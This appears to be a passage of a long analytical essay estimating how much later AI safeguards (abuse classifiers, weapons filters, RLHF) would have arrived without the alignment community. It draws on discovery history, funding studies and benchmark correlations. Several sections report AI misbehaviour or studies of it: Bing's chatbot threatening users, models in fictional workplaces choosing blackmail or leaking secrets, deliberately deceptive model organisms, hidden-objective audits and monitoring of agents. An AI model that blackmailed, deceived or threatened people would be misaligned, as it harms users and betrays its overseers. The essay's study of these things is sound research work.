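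The formula also assumes that groups succeed independently and that their number stays constant, which causes trouble in a field like AI. Their successes aren't independent if every group is waiting for the same thing, such as a language model good enough to test the technique on. If that model is two years away, ten groups will take at least two years, just as one would. The number of groups also rarely stays constant. If there is one rival with a rate of 0.25 now and there will be four such rivals after two years, the expected delay is about 2.2 years, whereas the formula with one group gives 4. An estimate that assumes the field stayed at its 2017 size, for example, will therefore make early contributors look more important than they were.

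We can use the same model to check how much we can infer from the twenty-year gap before Shannon. If everyone else together had a rate of 0.25 a year, the chance that none of them succeeded in twenty years is less than 1%. With a combined rate of 0.15, which implies an average further wait of just under seven years, the chance is about 5%. So if the rate was constant, a wait much shorter than seven years is hard to believe, but the gap doesn't establish that the wait would have been decades. If interest in communications was growing quickly by the 1940s, even seven years may be too long.

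### What the record of rivals leaves out

The biggest gap in the record is the missing work of researchers who stopped because someone else got there first. Clancy explains that the researchers who could have made a discovery independently are also the most likely to hear about it, and they then have little reason to continue. A discovery with a single author may therefore have had several rivals who moved on to other work once it was published.

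The number of independent duplicates, or twins, depends on how fast news travels. The blog post *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) models this for mathematical proofs. A second proof counts as independent only if it arrives before news of the first has spread, so the expected number of twins is the rivals' combined rate multiplied by the time the news takes. Suppose the rivals together produce proofs at a rate of 0.5 a year, so that the expected delay without the first prover is two years. The chance of a twin is then 39% if news takes a year to spread, but about 1% if it takes a week. The expected delay is the same in both cases, even though twins are much rarer in the second.

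AI researchers hear of one another's results within days, so a group close to inventing the same safeguard may drop its own version before publishing. The lack of an independent duplicate is therefore much weaker evidence that a safeguard's inventors were irreplaceable than it would be for a nineteenth-century invention. Drafts, grant applications and internal documents from around the time of publication would be more useful evidence, because they can show what other groups were already working on.

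Patent data show that secrecy leads some inventors to repeat work they can't see. According to a study that Clancy describes, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15% when the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, which was years earlier than before for many of them. Most of the overlap remained, but it is hard to say how much of that was true reinvention, because inventors may miss a public patent or may adapt one they know about without changing it enough.

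The opposite error is to count people as independent when they drew on the same source. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made. In England, Peter Durand patented a method of preserving food that appears to have been Nicolas Appert's. Potter tried to exclude such cases but admits that it is often impossible to be sure.

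A shared source is harder to spot when neither twin copied the other. Suppose two companies start using the same monitoring technique in the same month, and both teams got the idea from a paper by an alignment nonprofit. The companies are backups for each other but not for the nonprofit. Before using twins as evidence about a community, an estimator has to trace what both teams had read and where their staff had come from. If the idea came from that community, the pair doesn't show that others would have developed the technique without it.

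Twins from different institutions are more informative. The management scholar Michaël Bikard detects twin papers by looking for pairs that scientists repeatedly cite together in the same set of brackets, since such papers probably report the same finding. His algorithm found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The papers in a pair tend to have similar text and to appear close together in time, often next to each other in the same journal issue. A pair with one paper from a university and one from a company would be good evidence that each institution could have made the finding without the other, as long as they didn't share an earlier source.

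Such pairs are probably harder to find for safeguards than for biology. The algorithm only works if both groups publish and other people cite both papers, and company product teams publish little. INSEAD Knowledge notes that several teams can share credit for a scientific discovery but not for a technological invention. A team that finishes second with a commercial filter has no prize to claim and no journal to publish its work alongside the first team's. The record therefore probably understates how often companies would have developed the same safeguards independently.

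### Scientists cut off from one another

These methods use what rivals were doing to infer what would have happened. A more direct approach is to find a period when one community had to work without another's results. War and politics have produced a few such periods, when scientists on one side kept working but their results didn't reach the other.

The First World War split international science in two. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences that included both sides largely ceased. The share of scientists' citations that went to work from the other side fell by 85%. In a 2018 study that Clancy describes, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger translated the titles of papers from both camps into English and compared them. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to its closest counterparts from Germany and its allies as to those from the United States.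 The similarity to the German side then fell every year until the war ended, and it didn't fully recover afterward.

The two sides' research diverged after they lost contact, which suggests that scientists depend a lot on one another for their choice of topic. If the same discoveries had been about to appear everywhere, the two sides should have continued along roughly the same path. But the comparison doesn't measure delay, because two groups can write about different things for four years and still reach the same important results within ten. The war may also have changed what each side needed from its scientists, so the loss of contact may not explain all of the divergence.

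The Cold War lasted much longer, and Borjas and Doran (2012), in another study covered by Clancy, documented how far Soviet and American mathematics had drifted apart. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that for four decades attracted some of the best young mathematicians, including Vladimir Arnold, who opened the field of symplectic topology. Americans did far less work in these areas than the size of their mathematical community would suggest. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had been a puzzle for twenty years. Nobody in America had been able to help, but Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems.

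This is about as close as history comes to removing a research community. America had plenty of good mathematicians, but some Soviet results still had no American equivalent after decades. Most American mathematicians were working on other problems. In terms of the formula, there were many capable groups, but their rate on these problems was close to zero. For safeguards, this means we can't infer much about the delay from the number of talented machine-learning researchers unless some of them would have chosen the same problem.

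It is less clear how much the missing work mattered. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more, but the total number of papers and the citations to them didn't change much. Clancy suggests that either the most important ideas had crossed the Iron Curtain anyway or mathematicians on both sides had found them independently. Either explanation would fit the records of twin discoveries, in which other researchers also found the major results but often not the details.

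### A 40% smaller research budget

In 2025 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat published a study in *Science* of what would have happened to American medicine if its main public funder of research, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had been 40% smaller. The US government was proposing a cut of nearly that size at the time. The study used real grants and drugs, but no such cut took place during the years it covered.

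The NIH ranks applications with the help of scores from expert reviewers. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that the team used 27 years of these scores to identify the bottom 40% of funded grants, which a smaller agency would have turned down. They called these grants "at risk" and looked for links between those from 1980 to 2007 and the patents on 557 drugs that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. All the drugs had a new active ingredient and were small molecules, compact compounds that patients can often take as a pill.

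| Link between the drug's patents and NIH research | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| Cites at least one publication with NIH funding | 331 | 59.4% |
| Cites at least one publication from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51.4% |
| At least a quarter of citations go to at-risk research | 65 | 11.7% |
| Acknowledges NIH support directly | 40 | 7.2% |
| Acknowledges an at-risk grant directly | 14 | 2.5% |

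Depending on the row, between 2.5% and 51.4% of the drugs are linked to research that a smaller NIH wouldn't have funded. The percentages vary because the rows define a link differently, and none of them is the share of drugs that would not exist if the NIH had been smaller.

The 51.4% is the easiest figure to misread. A patent can cite dozens of papers, and one paper from an at-risk grant is enough to put the drug in this row. If a drug's patents cite four NIH-funded papers, and each has an independent 40% chance of coming from an at-risk grant, the chance that at least one does is 87%. In the real data, 286 of the 331 drugs with any link to NIH publications (86%) also had a link to at-risk ones. The 51.4% shows that the literature drug companies use includes NIH research of all grades, but not that any particular drug needed the weaker-scoring grants.

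Inventors also cite papers to describe the disease, to report a standard laboratory method, or to show how the new compound differs from old ones. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports the economists' own warning that a citation doesn't mean the drug could never have been developed without the study. This is why they added the stricter test of a quarter of all citations. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) concludes from the result that about 12% of drugs seem to depend substantially on at-risk grants. That goes too far, because a patent could draw a quarter of its citations from research that other laboratories were about to publish, and another could depend completely on one irreplaceable paper among the fifty it cites.

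The direct acknowledgements are better evidence of a close connection, since they identify a grant that supported the work behind the patent. They are also rare, partly because more than 90% of the patents in the official register of drugs mention no government funding. Of the 40 drugs whose patents had such an acknowledgement, 14 (35%) were linked to an at-risk grant, close to the 40% expected if reviewers' scores were unrelated to which grants led to drugs. With only 40 cases, this result could easily be luck, but it gives no reason to think that losing the lowest-scoring grants would have harmed medicine least.

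Other features of the study make the NIH look less important than it was. The register leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and other biological drugs, as well as medical devices and surgical techniques. Grants made after 2007 don't count, although some of them may have contributed to drugs approved by 2023. The method also misses NIH research that led to a drug only through further research, and it ignores scientists who would have left the field for lack of money. Good Science Project gives the example of the first treatment for sickle cell disease based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, whose patents don't cite the 1992 research that eventually led to the tool.

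We can estimate a delay from a link only if we know how the cited work contributed and how soon someone else would have done it. Suppose a drug's patent cites three at-risk findings, and that without the NIH grants each would have taken another two years on average to appear, independently of the others. If the drug needed all three, the expected delay is about 3.7 years, because the developers have to wait for the slowest. If any one of them was enough, the expected delay is only eight months. If the citations only described the disease, there is no delay, yet the patent would look the same in all three cases.

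Papers on AI safeguards present the same difficulty. For example, Anthropic's misuse-detection team credited a post by Redwood Research. To estimate the delay without Redwood, one would have to ask the team what they got from the post that they didn't already have, and then find out who else was working on that.

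## Testing whether commercial pressure would have produced the safeguard

American mathematicians left some fields studied by Soviet mathematicians almost untouched for decades because few of them had a reason to choose the same problems. Paying customers give companies a reason to work on the same problems. If chatbots insult people, every company that sells one hears similar complaints and has roughly the same tools to address them. The expected delay is 1 / (k × r), where k is the number of groups working on a problem and r is the yearly rate at which each succeeds, and demand raises both. Two groups with a yearly rate of 0.25 give an expected delay of two years. If an embarrassing failure brings in two more groups and persuades all four to spend enough to reach a rate of 0.5, the expected delay falls to six months.

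Removing a research community would also affect customer demand less than it would affect rivals, because customers would have disliked the insults even if no one had published papers on preventing them. But if the chatbot had come later, the complaints and the filter would have come later too.

### Three questions about demand

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examined why AI companies do safety research. The three kinds of incentive they considered can serve as a test of any safeguard:

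- Would it have made the product more useful?
- Would it have protected the company's reputation?
- Would it have helped the company to meet a regulation?

Robustness does well on all three. A reliable model can be used in cars and operating theatres, where regulators may demand proof of reliability. It also spares its maker the kind of bad publicity Microsoft got when the first version of Bing Chat threatened users. Training on human feedback also does well, which is one reason people dispute how much credit its inventors deserve.

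Delaney and colleagues used the incentives to allow for unpublished research and to predict what companies would do next. Applying them to the past takes more care, because each incentive has to be judged as it would have been at the time, in the imagined world. Strong demand in 2026 is weak evidence that demand would have produced a safeguard that arrived in 2022. Regulation is the hardest of the three to judge, since the community under study may have helped bring it about. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models. If warnings from alignment researchers helped get that requirement into the law, companies in a world without those researchers would not have faced it. The EU's right to have personal data erased is a safer example. Privacy concerns of that kind first drew attention to unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model.

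### What companies published

Delaney and colleagues collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server by title keyword for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They then assigned each of the 80 papers to the topic that fitted it best.

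| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

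The top four topics account for 86% of the papers. Delaney and colleagues saw weak incentives and little prospect of change for three of the other topics.

Model organisms of misalignment are simple models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as a tendency to deceive people, to study it. Customers don't ask for them, and news that a company is building deceptive AI could frighten the public. The results might also encourage regulators to act, or help show in court that the company knew of a danger.

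Multi-agent safety deals with accidents that arise when several AI systems interact. It has some commercial value for companies that sell agents. But when products from different companies cause harm together, it is hard to say who is to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent that harm.

Safety by design is research into alternatives to today's deep learning that would be safer from the start, for instance because they come with mathematical proofs. Any benefit is far off, and the first such systems might be less capable than ordinary ones.

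The counts are rough. An error in the code left the first version with only 61 papers, the number IAPS still gives on its web page. Commenting on *IAPS* (2024), Stein-Perlman's post sharing the study, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. Oscar Delaney replied that neither search had picked up most of the papers Conmy listed, and that adding them for only one company would be inconsistent. The count of zero for multi-agent safety is also too low, according to the study itself, because DeepMind had done relevant work that fell outside the search.

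After two years, the forecast has proved more accurate in some areas than in others. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and had teams try to discover it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). The same year, *Agentic Misalignment*, also from Anthropic, tested whether models in fictional workplaces would resort to blackmail or leak secrets. Wang, Han and colleagues used such scenarios on a range of models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) and found that Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Google DeepMind researchers addressed multi-agent safety, the risks from many AI agents acting together, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Safety by design fits the forecast better. A British government agency has put £59 million into AI with formal safety guarantees, while the leading companies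 have kept building with deep learning.

Anthropic's work on model organisms doesn't show that commercial incentives were stronger than they looked. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic researchers pioneered the topic and might continue working on it against the company's commercial interest. If they did, the work depended on what those particular people cared about, and it would probably have come much later without them.

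Control is a different case. It had no papers in 2024, but OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents is now a form of it. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to take up control if outside researchers showed that it worked. Companies that sell agents now have an obvious use for it, but they might not have started without the outsiders' work, because a safeguard can become commercially attractive only after someone else has funded the uncertain early stage.

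### Input and output classifiers

Input and output classifiers are a good case for the test because they have a long history involving several kinds of organisation.

The technique began with comment sections. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) trace the use of machine learning to detect harassment to a 2009 paper, and mention later work on comments from Yahoo's news and finance pages. They worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and at Jigsaw, a Google unit. At least ten crowd workers judged each of 115,737 Wikipedia comments. A classifier trained on those judgments did as well as the pooled opinion of three workers, and then scored 63 million comments. Wikipedia had a rule against personal attacks, and community members had asked for research on the problem. In a Wikimedia survey, 54% of people who had been harassed said they took less part in the project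 where it had happened, a loss that would also worry a commercial website.

Facebook carried the idea over to chatbots. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), people searched for offensive messages that a classifier missed, and the researchers retrained it on what they found. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues used a classifier to check both the user's messages and the bot's replies. If either looked unsafe, the bot gave a stock answer or changed the subject. They trained the classifier partly on the Wikipedia comments and added 5,784 conversations in which people tried to get bots to say something offensive. Facebook's researchers wanted a chatbot that was pleasant to talk to and didn't repeat the abuse in its training data, and they already called a separate classifier a "classic" approach. Facebook later used one in its public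 chatbot BlenderBot 3, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes how the developers updated the classifier with real conversations.

Google's version appears in Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), *LaMDA*. LaMDA, a conversational language model, wrote several possible replies, and a classifier removed the unsafe ones. The developers made this classifier by training LaMDA further on crowd workers' labels. They took their safety goals from Google's published AI principles and said they were following earlier chatbots in using a separate safety layer. They added that the work could count, at a high level, as aligning AI with human values. The alignment community's language had clearly reached Google by then, but the technique came from chatbot moderation.

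*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI moderation model that detects sexual and hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. These categories are close to what a social network's moderators look for. A later version also classifies images, and in *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) outside researchers tried it on customer reviews and social media posts. Ordinary commercial need seems enough to explain why the model was developed.

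Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in early 2025, were instead meant mainly to block help with chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The developers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate training examples from it, and trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. In Anthropic's tests, an updated version increased the computation needed to run the model by about 24% and made it refuse ordinary requests slightly more often. People worried about advanced AI had written the Anthropic safety framework that called for such protections.

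Filters of this general kind now provide much of the protection. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores entirely because the companies' moderation systems blocked the test prompts before the models could answer.

The test gives different answers for the two uses of the technique:

| | Filter for abusive content | Filter for help with weapons |
|---|---|---|
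| More useful product? | Yes, since people avoid a chatbot that insults them | Hardly, since it adds cost and blocks some harmless questions |
| Better reputation? | Yes, since failures are frequent and easy to share | Yes, but mostly after an incident or a public warning |
| Regulation? | Some, such as rules on hate speech | Some, but recent and perhaps due in part to the community |
| Who built it early? | Wikimedia, Facebook, Google | Anthropic |

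Without the alignment community, the abuse filter would probably have arrived at about the same time. The weapons filter would have come later, because companies would have had no reason to build it before something went wrong. The delay might not have been long, since they would already have had classifiers they could retrain. Six months to two years seems plausible, but that range is a judgement.

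### What improves with capability alone

Models might have become safer in some ways just by becoming more capable, without anyone building a safeguard. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this on safety benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was the weighted combination of its results on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then compared the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation, and −100% the reverse order. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means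 a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Good answers about long texts, a test used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising what people find morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
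| Human-written jailbreaks | Keeping to refusals under pressure | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the benchmarks in the top four rows look much like further tests of capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

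If a score rises with capability, companies would probably have raised it anyway by training larger models, so a research community deserves little credit for the rise. If it doesn't, improving it took some other kind of work, though not necessarily by that community. The jailbreak result showed that more capable models were no better at holding to their refusals, which helps explain why companies still needed filters. The WMDP result shows a danger that grows with capability.

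A high correlation may partly reflect the work of safety staff, because the companies that train the largest models also tend to employ the most of them. Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. In those models, TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7%, which suggests that much of the improvement comes with scale.

Later studies mostly agree that the answer depends on what the benchmark measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to scores on other benchmarks with the same label, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. In one popular bias test, a model reads that Maria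 and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and models' accuracy on the test tracked their reasoning scores more closely than their scores on other bias tests.

Tests of behaviour show less benefit from capability. In *PropensityBench* (2025), the correlation between general capability and safe behaviour was only about 0.10, where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge completed more tasks (+0.60) but avoided blackmail and leaking less often (−0.44). The second figure shrank to −0.16 when they expanded the group from 21 models to 40, so the apparent harm from capability may be an accident of the sample. More usefully, they found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in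 safety depending on who made them, which would be odd if safety simply came with scale.

Safety can also improve with model size, but more slowly than capability. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning tasks for robots. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of workable plans by 26.8 percentage points, but the share of safe plans by only 12.0. The gain in safe plans came mainly from more plans being workable, not from more careful planning.

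A safeguard that doesn't come free may still be cheap. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models the effort needed to bring a risk down to a fixed level as

B(N) = a × N^α

where N is the size of the model and a is a constant. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. For stated willingness to behave in risky ways, Canale measured an α of 0.48 in a family of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A model ten times larger would then need about three times as much corrective training, which is a smaller share of its developer's budget. For sycophancy the estimate was 0.89, too uncertain to settle whether the share would fall. A low α makes it more believable that companies would have paid for a safeguard once they wanted it, but it doesn't make them want it any sooner.

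### A cheaper and worse substitute

Commercial demand might have produced only a poor substitute for the safeguard. Companies have the most reason to fix what customers can see, and safety is often hard to see. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may prefer safety evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass, and that outside evaluators who depend on its business may provide them.

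R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, shows how a weak substitute could win customers. The model reads records of what AI agents did and says which ones were unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives

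F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A buyer who compared only the main score would prefer the useless program to those five. Similarly, Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a company can easily improve its score on harmful requests by making its product refuse more often.

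The remedy is to estimate two delays, one for any safeguard of that kind and one for a safeguard about as good as the real one. Without community A, a company might have deployed a list of banned words within a month, but no filter as accurate as the original for another 18 months. The first delay makes the community look almost irrelevant, but the second is usually closer to what people want to know. The two delays are probably similar for abuse filters, because Facebook and Google were already working on better classifiers, but they could differ by years for tests of dangerous capabilities.

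### Shared staff

The test treats a company's safety work as evidence of what companies do for commercial reasons, but some of that work came from members of the alignment community. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three companies they studied. They left such values out of their analysis of incentives because it was unclear how they would affect which topics the companies chose. Ren and colleagues describe a clearer case in scalable oversight, which became popular among effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but attracted little interest from other AI researchers. Papers on it from those two companies are very weak evidence of what an ordinary software company would have done.

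The community also should not get credit for everything its members did at work. A company that needed an abuse filter would have found someone else to build it if the engineer who did had never heard of AI alignment and so never taken the job. Credit should depend more on why the company created the job than on what the engineer believed.

Repeating the test without evidence from companies or teams that the community helped to create can show how much this affects an estimate. The conclusion about abuse filters hardly changes, because the work at Yahoo, Wikimedia and Facebook remains. Little evidence is left for interpretability, because Anthropic wrote most of the papers counted by Delaney and colleagues, who suspected that the company's values and history explained this better than commercial incentives did.

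## A worked case: training on human feedback

Training on human feedback does well on all three questions about demand, so it should be one of the easier safeguards to imagine companies building on their own. Its history is also unusually well documented. In 2023, one of its inventors and a critic publicly debated whether others would have built it anyway, and both gave numerical estimates of its effect on AI progress.

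### How the technique works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a person would pick. The reward model then scores the language model's new answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

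The reward model gives each answer a score r. Developers assume that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person chooses A is 73%. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same result, because only the difference matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

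The main alternative is imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers, or pick good ones the model has produced, and the model learns to write similar answers. This is much easier to set up because it needs no reward model or trial and error. The dispute over credit depends largely on how much worse imitation works.

### From early experiments to ChatGPT

Casper and colleagues trace the idea to revealed preference theory, a part of economics that infers people's goals from their choices. The formula above goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. From about 2008, Knox and Stone trained simple computer agents on a human trainer's feedback. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues published a way to learn a reward function from comparisons of whole attempts at a task, and Wilson and colleagues published one that used short segments instead. These researchers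 worked on reinforcement learning, not on robustness or anomaly detection, so their work would probably have changed little without academic ML safety.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) took its basic approach from Akrour's group and its way of asking for feedback from Wilson's. The team described its main contribution as scale. Akrour's group had worked with at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and a reward built from hand-chosen features. Wilson's group had used simulated preferences instead of real people's. The 2017 team used neural networks to control simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to play Atari games.

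Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. Half an hour to five hours of this work was enough for most of the standard tasks, although people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody knew how to write a reward by hand. The team collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time, because the clips were short.

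The alignment community's part in this is clear. The paper's six authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and they presented the method as a step towards AI whose objectives match people's. Paul Christiano later recalled that most machine-learning researchers at the time thought it would cost too much to train AI on human judgements. But other researchers were working on similar methods. In 2017 MacGlashan and colleagues also trained agents on feedback from real people, though their agents learned only while a trainer was watching, which would have been impractical for games that take thousands of hours to learn. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), an academic survey, treats preference learning as one of several kinds of human guidance and the 2017 method as an extension of earlier work.

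Getting from robots to a public chatbot took more than five years:

- Mid-2017: Christiano and Alec Radford try the technique on an older type of language model, with discouraging results.
- 2018: Geoffrey Irving starts a larger team at OpenAI to apply it to language models.
- September 2019: the team publishes its first results.
- September 2020: a follow-up on summarising text works well enough to suggest that the technique is ready for products.
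- March 2022: a group under Ryan Lowe publishes the paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

Human reviewers shaped ChatGPT under written guidelines, which OpenAI revised that December after hearing from users, according to Fortune (2023).

The date when training on human feedback arrived depends on how it is defined. Late November 2022 is a reasonable date for the full technique, which includes training against a reward model. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 that month, a few days before ChatGPT, and lists it as trained this way. Earlier that year, OpenAI sold text-davinci-002, which was fine-tuned on the answers that reviewers had rated highest. That is a form of human feedback, but it doesn't involve a reward model.

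### Christiano against Habryka

In January 2023 Christiano, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, published a defence of the early work on human feedback. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that the work had mostly removed an obstacle to selling AI.

Christiano replied that the technique had mattered little to sales so far, because imitation gave results nearly as good. In Christiano's view, ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could try, and because the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come. Training it on good sample conversations would have had much the same effect. Christiano also argued that the technique "was definitely going to be done sooner or later", since John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement-learning specialist who had moved to language models after the success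 of GPT-3 and would have tried this or something equally good.

Habryka thought human feedback was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. No lab focused on capabilities had built its own version in the year and a half between the two releases, though other labs should have had it too if it was so obvious. Anthropic had one, but he didn't count it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also discounted Schulman, who cared about safety, and wanted an example from an organisation without such ties.

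Habryka's dates are off, but correcting them helps the argument. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so the gap was about 29 months. If the independent labs together had a constant success rate of one a year, the chance of no success in 29 months would be about 9%. At one every two years, it would be about 30%. A gap this long makes an average wait of a few months hard to believe, but it fits an average wait of two years reasonably well.

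The other labs also didn't have to invent the technique, because OpenAI had described it publicly in 2019 and 2020 and anyone could have copied it. This suggests that they lacked interest, which agrees with Christiano's reply that OpenAI had done the work before it mattered commercially and that others would have done it once it did. The two positions are therefore closer than they look. Neither Christiano nor Habryka said when the work would have started to matter commercially, and the safeguard's delay depends mostly on that date.

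Some groups were already close to this method. By early 2022 Google was filtering LaMDA's replies with a classifier trained on crowd workers' labels. The remaining step was to use such a classifier as a source of reward in training. In 2019 Natasha Jaques, then at MIT, and colleagues had trained a chatbot with rewards based on signs that users were enjoying the conversation. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow on human judgements in 2022, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI, so Habryka could fairly have discounted that example as well.

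### What their numbers measure

Christiano guessed that his own work on human feedback and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a fraction of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by days. The larger figures concern ChatGPT:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment in AI because of ChatGPT | Accepted $10 billion, on Habryka's broad definition of AI investment | $10 billion |
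| How much sooner advanced AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

At first Christiano found the $10 billion completely unreasonable. But Habryka was comparing it with total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, including internal spending at companies such as Google and Microsoft, of which $10 billion is only 2–5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size might speed up AI by one or two weeks, and that the release's other effects could bring the total to four weeks.

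Habryka's estimate was higher for two reasons. ChatGPT's success drew money towards the most advanced AI, and Habryka guessed that a dollar spent there sped up AI progress three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI. ChatGPT may also have started a race between Google and Microsoft. After analysts reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, Habryka raised the estimate of its impact by another 50%.

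Human feedback accounts for only part of this effect. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to the technique, which would put its share at 4 to 8 weeks or more. Christiano would have attributed much less.

All these figures describe how much sooner AI arrived, not how much later the safeguard would have arrived without the alignment community. Someone could accept Habryka's 16 weeks and still think Google would have trained a chatbot on human feedback by the spring of 2023. The figures are useful mainly for estimating the exposure gap.

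### Two comparisons with imitation

Christiano compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 to judge how well imitation worked. Only the later model was trained against a reward model, and side-by-side tests suggested a real but modest improvement.

This comparison has several problems. OpenAI warned that its models could differ in training data as well as method, so the improvement may have had other causes. Text-davinci-002 was also trained to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, so the comparison can't show how a model without any human feedback would have behaved. And the tests mostly measured average quality on ordinary tasks. One participant in the discussion guessed that training against a reward model does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones. Others noted that tests on tame questions show little about how a model responds when people try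 to provoke it, which is when a safeguard has to work.

Bing's chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to provide the missing test. Microsoft released it on 7 February 2023, and it soon threatened users and declared its love for Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter. Habryka relied on an outside analyst's guess that Microsoft had used imitation instead of RLHF. If so, imitation, the next-best method, had produced a chatbot that no company could sell, and Habryka predicted that Microsoft would need human feedback to fix it.

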